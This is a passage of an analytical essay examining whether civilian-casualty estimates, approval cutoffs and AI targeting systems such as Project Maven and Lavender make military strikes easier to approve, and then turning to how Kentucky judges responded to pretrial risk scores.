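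When civilians were harmed, 70% of cases resulted from a failure to identify the target correctly and 22% from a weapon malfunction. Only 8% resulted from a deliberate decision that the military advantage outweighed the expected harm. Out of 10,000 operations, fewer than 100 would harm civilians, with at most 70 doing so through misidentification, 22 through malfunctions and 8 through deliberate trade-offs.

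The casualty estimate mainly informs the deliberate trade-offs. It assumes that the target has been correctly identified and, as the manual states explicitly, that weapons will work as designed. In *Guest Post*, an article for the website Lawfare, McNeal illustrates the problem with a three-room building. Planners may predict that a 1,000-pound bomb would kill everyone in the first two rooms and nobody in the third. A 500-pound bomb, or one that explodes in the far corner of the first room, might spare the second. But if the fighters have moved to the third room and civilians have taken their place in the first, a strike planned this way would kill the civilians.

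Other evidence supports McNeal's ranking of the causes. A footnote in the manual says that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, according to feedback from operations. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Larry Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff, also names misidentification as the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and says it had received less attention than collateral damage. In one kind of case, aircraft attacked people digging beside roads used by military forces, but the people turned out to be doing nothing hostile. Lewis's review also covers shootings at checkpoints, so it does not confirm the 70% figure.

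This limits what a better casualty estimate can achieve. If an improved version prevented every harmful incident that now results from a deliberate trade-off, it would remove 8% of the incidents that still occur. By the break-even rule, about 9% more strikes would cancel that gain, provided the new strikes had the same rates of misidentification and malfunction. This calculation covers only improvements to the existing method. McNeal's figures don't show how many incidents the method already prevents, because they include no comparable strikes carried out without it.

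Some evidence suggests that careful planning helps. Lewis cites an independent assessment of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which judged pre-planned US attacks relatively effective at minimising civilian casualties. The main concern was hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders in cities. In such cases, a pilot or an observer on the ground may make a quick verbal estimate, which the manual describes as a "degraded mode" with more risk. McNeal's figure of under 1% excludes strikes that did not follow the full method, which may be the most dangerous.

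The figure also depends on the military finding out whom it has killed. According to Lewis's review, reliable numbers for Afghanistan became available only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, so any part of McNeal's count that covers earlier years rests on weaker records. Missed deaths could distort the shares too. A commander who knowingly accepts civilian casualties expects to find them, but after a strike on a group believed to be fighters, the military may have no reason to look for civilians among the dead.

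McNeal's three causes add up to 100%, leaving no share for strikes that hit the right target with a working weapon but kill civilians nobody knew were there. *Mistakes in War* (2024) lists the failure to detect civilians as a separate cause from misidentification, along with secondary explosions and civilians who enter the area after the weapon is released. Either McNeal's data contained no such cases, or whoever compiled it put them in another category, or the military never discovered them.

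### The Mosul strike

On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft dropped a guided bomb of about 500 pounds on a building in western Mosul, Iraq, where two Islamic State snipers were firing from the second floor. The bomb had a delayed fuze. It killed the snipers, but 105 civilians also died. A Pentagon investigation concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had planted.

The strike killed 105 civilians, although the two snipers it targeted were correctly identified and the weapon worked. No one had decided that killing the snipers justified that many civilian deaths. According to Defense Daily, the officer who approved the strike did not know that more than 100 people were in the building. The investigating officer concluded that the approving officer would have refused had he known. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days before the strike.

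The planners had used two options the method recommends, a precision-guided weapon and a delayed fuze. A delayed fuze lets the bomb explode inside the target building, where the walls absorb some of the blast and fragments. This protects people in the street and in neighbouring houses, but not civilians sheltering in the building.

The manual also excludes secondary explosions, on the grounds that nobody can measure or predict them consistently. It advises commanders to remain aware of the extra risk, but leaving it out of the casualty estimate has the same effect on the total as entering zero. The exclusion is understandable, since a made-up number for hidden explosives might be worse than none.

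The method also leaves out people passing by in cars or on foot, unless planners can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. Planners can reduce the risk to passers-by by watching a site for longer, but the Mosul strike shows that they may go ahead with a strike even when the weather prevents them from watching the site at all.

The strike also shows why the number of incidents is a poor measure of harm. In a count like McNeal's, Mosul would be one incident, the same as a strike that injured one person. If one of 1,000 operations killed 105 people and the rest harmed nobody, the incident rate would be 0.1%, but the average would be about one death for every ten operations. A reviewer needs both figures, because the incident rate can look excellent even when a few undetected failures account for most of the deaths.

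### Nobody has compared the estimates with the results

In 2018, Larry Lewis and Ryan Goodman wrote in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* that the military had never calibrated its formal estimation process against real-world data. They proposed a study to look for situations in which the estimates were regularly too high or too low.

Parts of the method have an empirical basis. According to the manual, its data on weapon effects come from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. But a casualty estimate also depends on how many people are thought to be in a building, and if that number is wrong, the estimate can be wrong even when the blast radius is accurate.

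Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily that his team used old census figures when planning strikes on Iraq in 2003. The 2015 manual bases its tables on maximum densities for each activity, which should raise the estimates, but undetected crowds and explosions left out of the estimates lower them. Nobody can say which error is larger without comparing the estimates with outcomes.

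The Pentagon later rejected measuring its software's performance. Around 2021, its spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that statistics isolating one tool's effect on civilian casualties were generally not practical to produce, because so many other factors contribute. The Pentagon also said it regularly updated the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Lewis replied that such statistics were both practical and necessary, given the differences between predicted and actual damage.

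Howard's point is a fair objection to measuring how many lives a tool saves, since that requires knowing what would have happened without the tool, but checking calibration does not require knowing this.

The hard part of calibration is finding out how many people a strike killed. Garlasco said that US forces had stopped investigating on the ground in Afghanistan in 2015, and that without those investigations nobody checked the expected deaths against the actual ones. Video from the air may show a few bodies but miss dozens of people under the rubble. If planners predict two deaths and twelve people die, but the video shows only two, the estimate will appear to be exactly right. Lewis and Goodman warned in Just Security that undercounting deaths after strikes will probably lead planners to underestimate them before later strikes.

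Better calibrated estimates of civilian harm may not reduce the total harm. Lewis and Goodman noted that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom to act, which could mean more strikes.

There is still no public sign that the Pentagon has compared its casualty estimates with outcomes. It has continued to revise the method, and a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) for the five-day course that qualifies analysts cites an edition from July 2024. But new weapons data or clearer instructions could be the reason for a new edition, so the revisions alone do not show that anyone has tested the estimates.

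### Whether the number displaces judgement

Even a well-calibrated estimate could have a bad effect on the person who reads it. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note on military AI, Jessica Dorsey argues that militaries increasingly translate legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistical models, such as casualty estimates, blast radius calculations and risk matrices. AI systems that analyse intelligence and recommend actions extend this trend because they produce such outputs faster and for more targets.

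Dorsey worries that commanders under time pressure will defer to the output instead of thinking through the particular case. An algorithm could then appear to justify a strike that breaks the law. If this happened quickly and on a large scale, civilian harm could increase. Dorsey also questions the reassurance that a human makes the final decision. If everyone assumes that human oversight will catch a system's mistakes, they may treat those mistakes as less serious than they are.

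The mechanism is plausible and combines two of the routes to easier approval described earlier, over-reliance on a tool and faster decisions. But the note does not measure how often commanders defer to a casualty estimate or how many strikes they approve as a result. A commander without an estimate still has to guess how many people will die. That guess can also be wrong, and nobody can check it afterwards if it was never written down.

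The military writers in Just Security had defended the method against earlier critics. They describe the estimate as one of several precautions, along with identification rules, no-strike lists and orders that restrict particular kinds of attack. One drone can watch a site in advance, and a second can look for passers-by while the first guides the weapon. They think the duty to take precautions protects civilians more in practice than the proportionality test does, because the test compares two unlike things that are each hard to measure. They add that critics who focus on failed operations overlook those in which the precautions worked.

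Experience in Afghanistan supports this defence. According to McNeal, the commander of a special operations task force noticed that civilian casualties were more likely when aircraft supporting ground troops struck residential compounds. The commander restricted such strikes, and incidents fell sharply. The international force later adopted the restriction more widely. Lewis's review for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that efforts to reduce civilian casualties in Afghanistan did not appear to reduce mission effectiveness or increase casualties among friendly forces. Commanders reduced harm by learning from past incidents and restricting a type of strike, without needing a more precise estimate.

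The defence works only if the other precautions are in place. An accurate no-strike list needs staff to maintain it, and a second drone may be in use elsewhere. The law requires only feasible precautions, so a shortage of staff or drones can reduce what commanders are required to do. The military writers themselves say that many of these procedures come from wars against insurgents and would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength. In such a war, commanders might still have the casualty estimate but less of the information meant to correct it.

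Lewis and Goodman had already written that the military tends to prioritize identifying combatants and puts fewer resources into learning where civilians are. So Dorsey's critics can be right that doctrine treats the estimate as one input among many, and the estimate can still carry more weight in practice because the other inputs are poor.

### Cuts to the staff who study civilian harm

The Pentagon opened its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023 to help prevent and respond to civilian harm. The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Two defence officials said the number was still nine in July 2026. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and was developing an AI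 assistant to speed up its assessments.

Officials told Turse that the remaining staff cannot investigate major incidents, such as a US attack in February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments until the Pentagon pushed him out, said that the centre now has little or no influence on operations. Bryant has reason to be critical, but the staffing figures come from the Pentagon's own report.

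The cuts weaken the claim that other precautions make up for gaps in the estimate. They also make calibration harder, since it depends on good records of who died. An AI assistant might help a small team read reports and compare accounts of an incident more quickly. But it cannot recover testimony that nobody collected, and it may repeat the undercounts in any incomplete strike records it uses.

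## Finding out whether estimates made strikes easier to approve

If better estimates made commanders more willing to strike, approval records should show it, but most of those records are secret. The public evidence is less direct and includes a few approval figures from Iraq, rule changes that can be compared with strike counts, experiments on American attitudes, and reporting on AI targeting systems.

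### A limit designed to settle arguments

The *non-combatant cutoff value* is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs more senior approval. It has at times been a restraint, but one officer who was present at the start remembers it having a different purpose.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, ran the cell that operated Predator drones on the first day of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. He told Defense Daily that a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car with four people, whom Gersten's team took for bodyguards. A military lawyer in Florida said they could not prove it and refused to allow the shot, and Omar drove away. A few months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on casualty limits in advance. Gersten says these were mainly for use against lawyers and other "second guessers". If the limit was six and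 four civilians were near the target, the commander could strike over a lawyer's objection.

This is the recollection of a man who resented the lawyers' involvement, but it shows how a cutoff can restrain the most harmful strikes while making less harmful ones easier to approve. A commander has to ask a superior about a strike above the cutoff, but below it, an officer can cite the estimate to end a discussion that would otherwise have taken place. Four expected deaths may be excessive for a minor target, yet the officer can point out that four is below the cutoff of six.

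How much the limit does of each depends on where commanders set it. It was 30 in Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, so a strike expected to harm even one civilian had to go to someone more senior for approval. The limit also varied with the target. Gersten said it was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for one on Osama bin Laden. The US relaxed its rules at the end of 2016.

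### The 2003 approvals

In July 2003, Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times that during the invasion of Iraq, air commanders had sent Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld more than 50 proposed strikes that exceeded the limit of 30 expected deaths. Rumsfeld approved all of them, accepting more than 1,500 expected deaths in total.

Rumsfeld's approval of every strike sent to him does not prove that the estimates had lowered anyone's threshold. Commanders may have sent up only the strikes they expected him to accept. Suppose planners began with 200 strikes above the limit, redesigned 100 with smaller bombs until they fell below it, and dropped 50 as not worth the deaths. Rumsfeld would then have seen the 50 strongest cases and might reasonably have approved them all. The approval rate would also be 100 percent if planners had sent up every idea they had and Rumsfeld had signed without reading.

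We also have nothing to compare the figure with. To show that estimates made approval easier, we would need to know how many of these strikes commanders would have ordered without an estimate of the likely deaths. They might have ordered some of them anyway.

These strikes are easily confused with another 50 from the same war, which were US strikes on Iraqi leaders. Human Rights Watch studied those and found that none had hit its intended target, which is evidence of poor intelligence on where the leaders were. The two groups may overlap, but they are defined differently, one by having an estimate above 30 and the other by being aimed at a leader.

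In 2015 and 2016, during the war against Islamic State, Gersten was deputy commander for operations in Iraq and Syria, and sometimes needed the limit raised to 14 or 15. His superior eventually told him to stop calling and to ring Central Command instead. Gersten says he woke its head, General Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night, and that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best.

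Gersten too may have asked only when he had a good case, and his figure is not a literal count. But the account includes what his superior said as well as the result, so it is more informative than the Rumsfeld figure. Austin returned the decision to the officer who had asked for permission. Having to make such a call may still make an officer hesitate, but it adds no second opinion on whether the deaths would be excessive.

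Researchers could use planning records to check whether the limit restrained strikes. The records would show how many strikes planners redesigned or abandoned before anyone senior saw them, and whether estimates bunch just under the limit. If 40 strikes had estimates of 26 to 30 and only five had estimates of 31 to 35, planners were probably adjusting either the strikes or the numbers to avoid asking for approval. Researchers could then compare the estimates with casualty counts. Strikes just under the limit should kill about as many people as predicted if planners had chosen smaller bombs, and more if planners had lowered the estimates without changing the strikes.

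### Dropping the cutoff

The Pentagon removed cutoff values from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that they had been neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018, disagreed. She said without a cutoff or something like it, the military lacked a "forcing mechanism" for discussing what civilian casualties were acceptable in a new campaign.

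Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, went further, claiming that civilian harm falls when the cutoff is 1 or 5 and is more likely to get out of control when it is higher. That is plausible, but commanders tend to want higher cutoffs for harder fights. Bombing a crowded city like Mosul would probably have killed more civilians than bombing a desert camp whatever the cutoff, so the pattern Woods describes could arise even if the cutoff had no effect.

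Critics objected to cutoffs for opposite reasons. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero predicted deaths went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Marc Garlasco, the former Pentagon targeting specialist, argued that a limit on predicted deaths does little good if nobody checks the predictions against actual deaths.

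Garlasco's objection is the more damaging, but it applies less to the conversation Holewinski wanted to protect. A commander who has to justify an estimate of five may ask who is in the building and how recent the information is, and those questions are useful even if the estimate is wrong. A high cutoff rarely prompts them. Abolishing a limit of zero is therefore probably a greater loss than abolishing a limit of 30, under which a strike with an estimate of 29 required no call to anyone.

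### The near-certainty rule

Approvals can also fall while the tools improve. In May 2013 President Obama issued guidance for strikes outside active war zones. Before approving a strike, officials had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured. New America and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted about 50 strikes in Pakistan in 2012, fewer than 30 in 2013 and three in 2016. Drones were no less precise in 2016 than in 2012, and the surveillance that makes a strike safer also made it possible to require near certainty.

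The rule cannot account for the whole decline. Strikes in Pakistan peaked at more than 120 in 2010 and had fallen by more than half before Obama issued the guidance. The US was also withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, had killed many of the people it was looking for, and faced objections from Pakistan's government. Officials may already have been practising some of the restraint that the guidance required.

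Somalia provides a test in the other direction. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed the near-certainty requirement there. The White House would neither confirm nor deny the designation. The Nation reports that commanders could now strike anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, without the earlier requirement that the person pose a threat to the United States, and that strikes needed less vetting by other agencies. Strikes had been infrequent from 2011 until then, and Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that they increased dramatically afterwards.

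After the Trump administration again lifted restrictions on strikes outside declared war zones in his second term, the US carried out a record 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that this was more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined. By 3 December 2026, US Africa Command had acknowledged another 106 strikes that year.

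Presidents who loosen the rules presumably also want more strikes, so the rule change and the increase may share a cause. Even so, the number of strikes rose after both relaxations, with much the same kinds of aircraft and sensors. That is better evidence than the fall in Pakistan alone that the approval threshold matters. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates in 2025, which makes it harder to learn what happened to harm per strike.

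### Survey experiments

Unlike strike counts, experiments can isolate the effect of a weapon or an estimate. Their weakness is that the participants are members of the public, who do not authorize strikes. The results are still relevant because elected leaders have some reason to care whether voters will accept a strike.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, report several experiments. In one, 1,000 Americans chose between attack plans that varied randomly in the weapon, the expected civilian casualties, the chance of success and other features. Replacing drones with ground troops made a plan about 7 percentage points less likely to be chosen, while raising expected civilian casualties from low to high made it 16 points less likely. The difference between drones and piloted aircraft was too small to distinguish from chance. A tool that credibly lowered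 a plan's expected civilian harm from high to low would therefore increase support about twice as much as one that took American soldiers out of danger.

McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that earlier experiments may have overstated even the modest advantage of drones. Leaders tend to choose drones for particular kinds of conflict, such as those where ground forces would face especially high risks. People who read that the US will send drones may therefore make different assumptions about the war itself, which could affect their answers. To address this, McDonald and Walsh reran and extended Walsh and Schulzke's design in three new experiments. James Igoe Walsh is an author of both works.

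#### Testing for moral hazard

Walsh and Schulzke also tested whether drones tempt people into unnecessary attacks. They recruited 1,241 people online to read about a planned US attack on insurgents who threatened a bridge in Iraq. Versions of the story differed in whether the US would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and in whether the alternatives, such as flying in more Iraqi soldiers, were likely or unlikely to work.

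If drones create moral hazard, people should care less about good alternatives when no American soldier is at risk. But good alternatives mattered in every case, cutting the odds of a more favourable answer by 49% for drones, 37% for piloted aircraft and 55% for ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that fears of moral hazard are overstated, at least when it comes to the American public's attitudes.

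The result is evidence against a large effect, but a moderate one is still possible. The regressions had fewer than 400 people for each type of attack, too few to measure the difference between 49% and 55% with any precision. Participants were also younger, better educated and more likely to be Democrats than the population. The experiment varied the danger to American soldiers and did not test whether a lower civilian casualty estimate makes people overlook alternatives, which is the more relevant temptation for an officer reading such an estimate.

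#### Precision and tolerance for civilian deaths

Another experiment in the book, run in 2013 with 731 people, did vary expected civilian harm. Participants read about a plan to strike insurgent hideouts near civilian homes in Pakistan. Some read that the attack would use precise missiles and that civilians had made up 3% of the dead in similar strikes the year before. Others read that it would use less accurate bombs and that the figure was 35% or 50%.

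People were more willing to approve strikes when the figure was lower. On a scale from 1 for strong approval to 4 for strong disapproval, the average was 2.36 for drones with the 3% figure, 3.01 with 35% and 3.14 with 50%. Piloted aircraft with the 3% figure averaged 2.32, almost the same as drones, so people were responding to the promised precision rather than the absence of a pilot. A harm-reducing tool would have the same effect if people believed its estimate.

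All the participants then learned that the strike had killed the insurgent leaders and also some civilians. Satisfaction fell by 0.63 points on a five-point scale among those who had expected a precise drone strike, but barely changed among those who had read about bombs. The drone group also wanted to pay victims' families more, about $30,000 on average compared with roughly $27,500 in the bomb group. Walsh (2015), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, also argues that people adjust their expectations to the weapon and so "have lower tolerance for attacks that result in civilian deaths".

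Precision therefore increases support before a strike, and it increases the political damage afterwards if civilians die. Walsh and Schulzke treat that damage as a new constraint on leaders. The constraint is probably weaker in practice than the increase in support, because approval comes first and people are disappointed only if they find out about the deaths.

The people in this experiment learned of the deaths at once. They had also started more favourable to the strike, so a larger fall in satisfaction does not mean they ended up less satisfied than the others.

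Another experiment, with 1,713 people, tested how people respond when officials have precise weapons but use them carelessly. Participants read about planned drone strikes in Yemen. In some versions, officials were confident that they could strike when no civilians were near. In others, officials had trouble telling who belonged to the insurgent group and planned to attack people who merely appeared to be members. Among participants who read nothing about the law and were told that the insurgents had attacked the United States, the careless version reduced the odds of a more favourable answer by about 70%. Describing the insurgents as a threat only to Yemen reduced the odds by about 40%. People also objected when told the strikes were illegal, but the effect was inconsistent when they were told that experts disagreed about the law, as experts usually do about real strikes.

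Later work suggests that an estimate could itself affect how people judge the deaths. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon* describes six experiments by a researcher named Roblin, in which support fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. A written estimate of 15 deaths makes it hard to call those deaths accidental. Publishing estimates might therefore restrain leaders, but the military rarely does so.

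### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and other images. Palantir, a US software company, supplies the system that combines the results and helps staff act on them. Maven's main purpose is to find targets and speed up decisions, but its supporters also present it as a way to reduce harm. A Palantir spokesperson called the technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

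In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked for signs of that protection in Somalia, where the US introduced Maven in December 2017. The table shows the study's counts, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
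| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly two thirds of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and a third from the increase in deaths per strike. This does not look like risk compensation, because there was no visible safety gain for the extra strikes to offset.

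The increase in strikes is too large to be due to chance. The increase in harm per strike is less certain because it is based on about nine harmful strikes in the earlier period and just over 30 in the later one. A single mass-casualty strike missing from the earlier records could turn that increase into a decrease.

The larger problem is that Trump had loosened the rules nine months before Maven arrived. The "before" period includes those nine months, so the comparison does not separate the old rules from the new ones, and the rise seems to have begun too early for Maven to have started it. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) reports Africa Command's own count of 35 strikes in 2017, a year that was almost over when Maven was introduced, and 47 in 2018. That is an increase of about a third, far less than the rise of nearly 140% between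 Airwars' two periods, although Airwars also counts strikes that the US has not acknowledged.

The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Africa Command attributed the increase to Somali forces, which had become more capable and were gathering information that produced more targets. The Pentagon had Maven throughout the Biden years, yet the US carried out fewer strikes in Somalia in those four years than in 2025 alone, which doesn't fit a simple account in which AI drives up the number of strikes.

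Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions nearly impossible. The study's more modest finding, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, still holds. The burden of proof is therefore on those who say the system protects civilians, since the Pentagon holds the records that could show it.

A detection tool can lead to a strike that nobody would otherwise have proposed. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi links this attack to a strike on three men who, according to the survivor, were driving home from work at an olive press. Two died, and the survivor lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.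 If the survivor's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was judging the people in it to be hostile.

### Cutoffs and target lists in Gaza

Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza describes a higher cutoff and a much longer list of targets at the same time. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers also said that early in the war they could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

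The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it did not use AI to identify or predict who was a militant, and that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders had to judge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive.

The evidence for a higher cutoff is stronger than the evidence for how officers used Lavender. In December 2024 The New York Times reported, from military orders and interviews with soldiers and officials, that on 7 October 2023 the army authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier conflicts, officers could seldom risk more than a few. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day but said they remained lawful.

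The same investigation found that officers often estimated how many civilians were in a building from mobile phone use across the surrounding area, without watching the building itself. An estimate that crude can satisfy a cutoff even if it is a poor guide to who will die. The Times also described an order of 8 October that allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Commanders lifted this limit two days later. After that, a longer target list could keep raising the total risk, because each new target came with permission to endanger up to 20 more civilians.

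None of this shows that software caused the army to accept more deaths. Its leaders raised the limit within hours of an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and they might have done so without it. If the officers' accounts are accurate, AI mattered because it supplied enough names for the army to use the new limit thousands of times. Human analysts would have worked more slowly and identified fewer of the junior militants, whose deaths offered the least military advantage to weigh against the civilians killed with them.

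### Iran and the Minab school

The US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 showed how quickly a military can now approve strikes. Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that US forces were using AI tools to sort through data and said that humans made the final decisions. The Washington Post reported that Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested and ranked targets and supplied coordinates.

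If 1% of those strikes harmed civilians, a slightly higher rate than in Gregory McNeal's figures for pre-planned operations, then about ten did so in a single day. But the pace alone does not show that AI made the strikes easier to approve, because planners had prepared for a war with Iran for years and may already have had many of the targets on file.

The attack on the elementary school in Minab happened on the first day. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of it. Officers had set the coordinates using outdated intelligence in which the building was still listed as military.

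Critics, including Democrats in Congress, asked whether Maven had picked out the school. The reported findings did not establish that it had, but they also did not rule out that the system contributed. Old data could have led to the same strike without AI. However, software that ranks targets from a database will pass on mistaken entries along with correct ones, and the faster it does so, the less time people have to notice that a building has become a school.

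Determining AI's part in the strike would require records of who last checked the entry for the school, whether the commander received the kind of warning about old images that the 2015 targeting manual required, and whether staff skipped a check they would have made at a slower pace. If planners believed the building was part of a naval base, a casualty estimate could have done little to prevent the deaths, because they would not have expected children inside.

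## Watching what judges do with a risk score

Courts share with researchers much of the kind of information about approvals that armed forces keep secret. Court files often include the risk score, the judge's decision and, if the defendant was released, whether they returned for the hearing or were arrested again. Researchers can use these files to check whether a harm-reducing tool changed judges' decisions. In one Wisconsin county, they also ran a randomised trial.

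A commander who refuses an air strike spares the people near the target, but a judge who refuses to release a defendant before trial harms that person, who has not been convicted and may lose a job while in jail. Releasing the defendant may harm someone else if the defendant commits a crime. A low risk score can therefore make it easier to release someone who goes on to hurt somebody, and a high score can make it easier to jail someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble.

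Judges mainly risk blame for letting people go. Voters can hold a rearrest against an elected judge, but nobody can see that a detention was needless, because a person in jail has no opportunity to miss a hearing.

### From yes-or-no questions to a recommendation

Kentucky's score shows how simple these tools can be. Court staff fitted a statistical model to past cases to find which facts about defendants were associated with missed hearings and rearrests, then turned the results into points for 12 yes-or-no questions. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, lists the questions in a study of the state's bail decisions. In the version used from March 2011, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points. A past misdemeanour conviction added two, as did a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and having no verified means of support added one.

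A defendant with all four would score 12. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so this defendant would be moderate. One missed hearing in an earlier misdemeanour case would add two points and raise the risk level to high. Staff gave the judge only the level, usually by phone, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

In 2013 Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, and does not use race or gender. It gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, along with a yes-or-no warning of violent crime.

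A person with a high risk score may still be unlikely to do harm. *Disparate Justice*, from the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, reports that 63% of released defendants at the highest risk of missing court appeared anyway, compared with 79% of all released defendants. If judges had jailed everyone in that highest-risk group, they would have detained nearly two people who would have appeared for each one who would not. These figures cover only people judges released, and those they jailed may have been riskier.

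Turning a risk score into a recommendation requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Statistics cannot settle this, because the same predictions are compatible with different cutoffs. In June 2011, a Kentucky law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. This group made up 90% of cases, but judges had been granting such release in only 32%. Albright (2024) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation matching what judges were already doing would have covered only scores below 4, whereas the legislature set the cutoff at 14.

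### Kentucky's judges respond, then drift back

The 2011 law also required judges to consider the risk level. Megan Stevenson, a law professor then at George Mason University, compared bail decisions before and after the change. The Intercept (2020) reports that in the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, with a larger rise among those at low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

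Even the early gain of 13 points was well short of what the law recommended. According to a policy brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The 13 points probably overstate how many more people went home, since some defendants spared money bail would have paid it and left jail anyway.

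Supporters of risk scores had hoped that the scores would help judges choose better whom to release, so that courts could release more people without more missed hearings or crimes. Stevenson's study offered little support for this hope, since missed hearings and rearrests did not fall.

The decline also shows that a large response in the first months can be as misleading as a small one. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer on the phone a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

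### The same prediction with a new recommendation

A judge who becomes more lenient after seeing a low score may have learned something about the defendant, or may just have gained an excuse for leniency. Most studies can't separate these explanations, because courts usually introduce the prediction and the recommendation together. In June 2011, however, Kentucky added only the recommendation. Judges could already hear the risk level before then, and staff calculated it the same way afterwards.

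Albright's model of the judge shows why this separates the two explanations. The judge in the model cares only about reputation. Let p be the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be rearrested, B the blame the judge would then face, and K the expected cost to the judge of jailing the person. The judge releases the defendant when

p × B < K

If B is 10 and K is 1, the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 10%. A recommendation to release cannot change p if the judge already knew the risk level, but it can reduce B, because the judge can point to the legislature that wrote the recommendation. If B falls to 5, the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 20%, even though no defendant has become safer. If recommendations only convey information, the 2011 law should not have changed judges' decisions.

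Albright tested this on about 131,000 initial bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. The comparison group was high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation. The law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so Albright left those offences out.

Among low- and moderate-risk cases, the rate of release without money bail was initially 31%. It rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to the change among high-risk cases.

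A second test compared defendants on either side of the line between scores of 13 and 14, who are nearly alike. After the law took effect, scoring 13 rather than 14 raised the chance of release without money bail by 13.7 percentage points. The recommendation caused only part of that increase, because the risk level also changed from high to moderate at the same line, and people just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the increase was 6.1 points, so the remaining 7.6 points are the effect of the recommendation. The release rate among cases that scored 14 was 16%.

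Some judges had not asked for the risk level before the law required it, so the recommendation may have given them new information. Albright estimated that judges had considered the level in about 81% of cases, and adjusting for this lowers the effect at the line from 7.6 to 6.2 points. The 81% figure is rough because only about three months of data precede the law.

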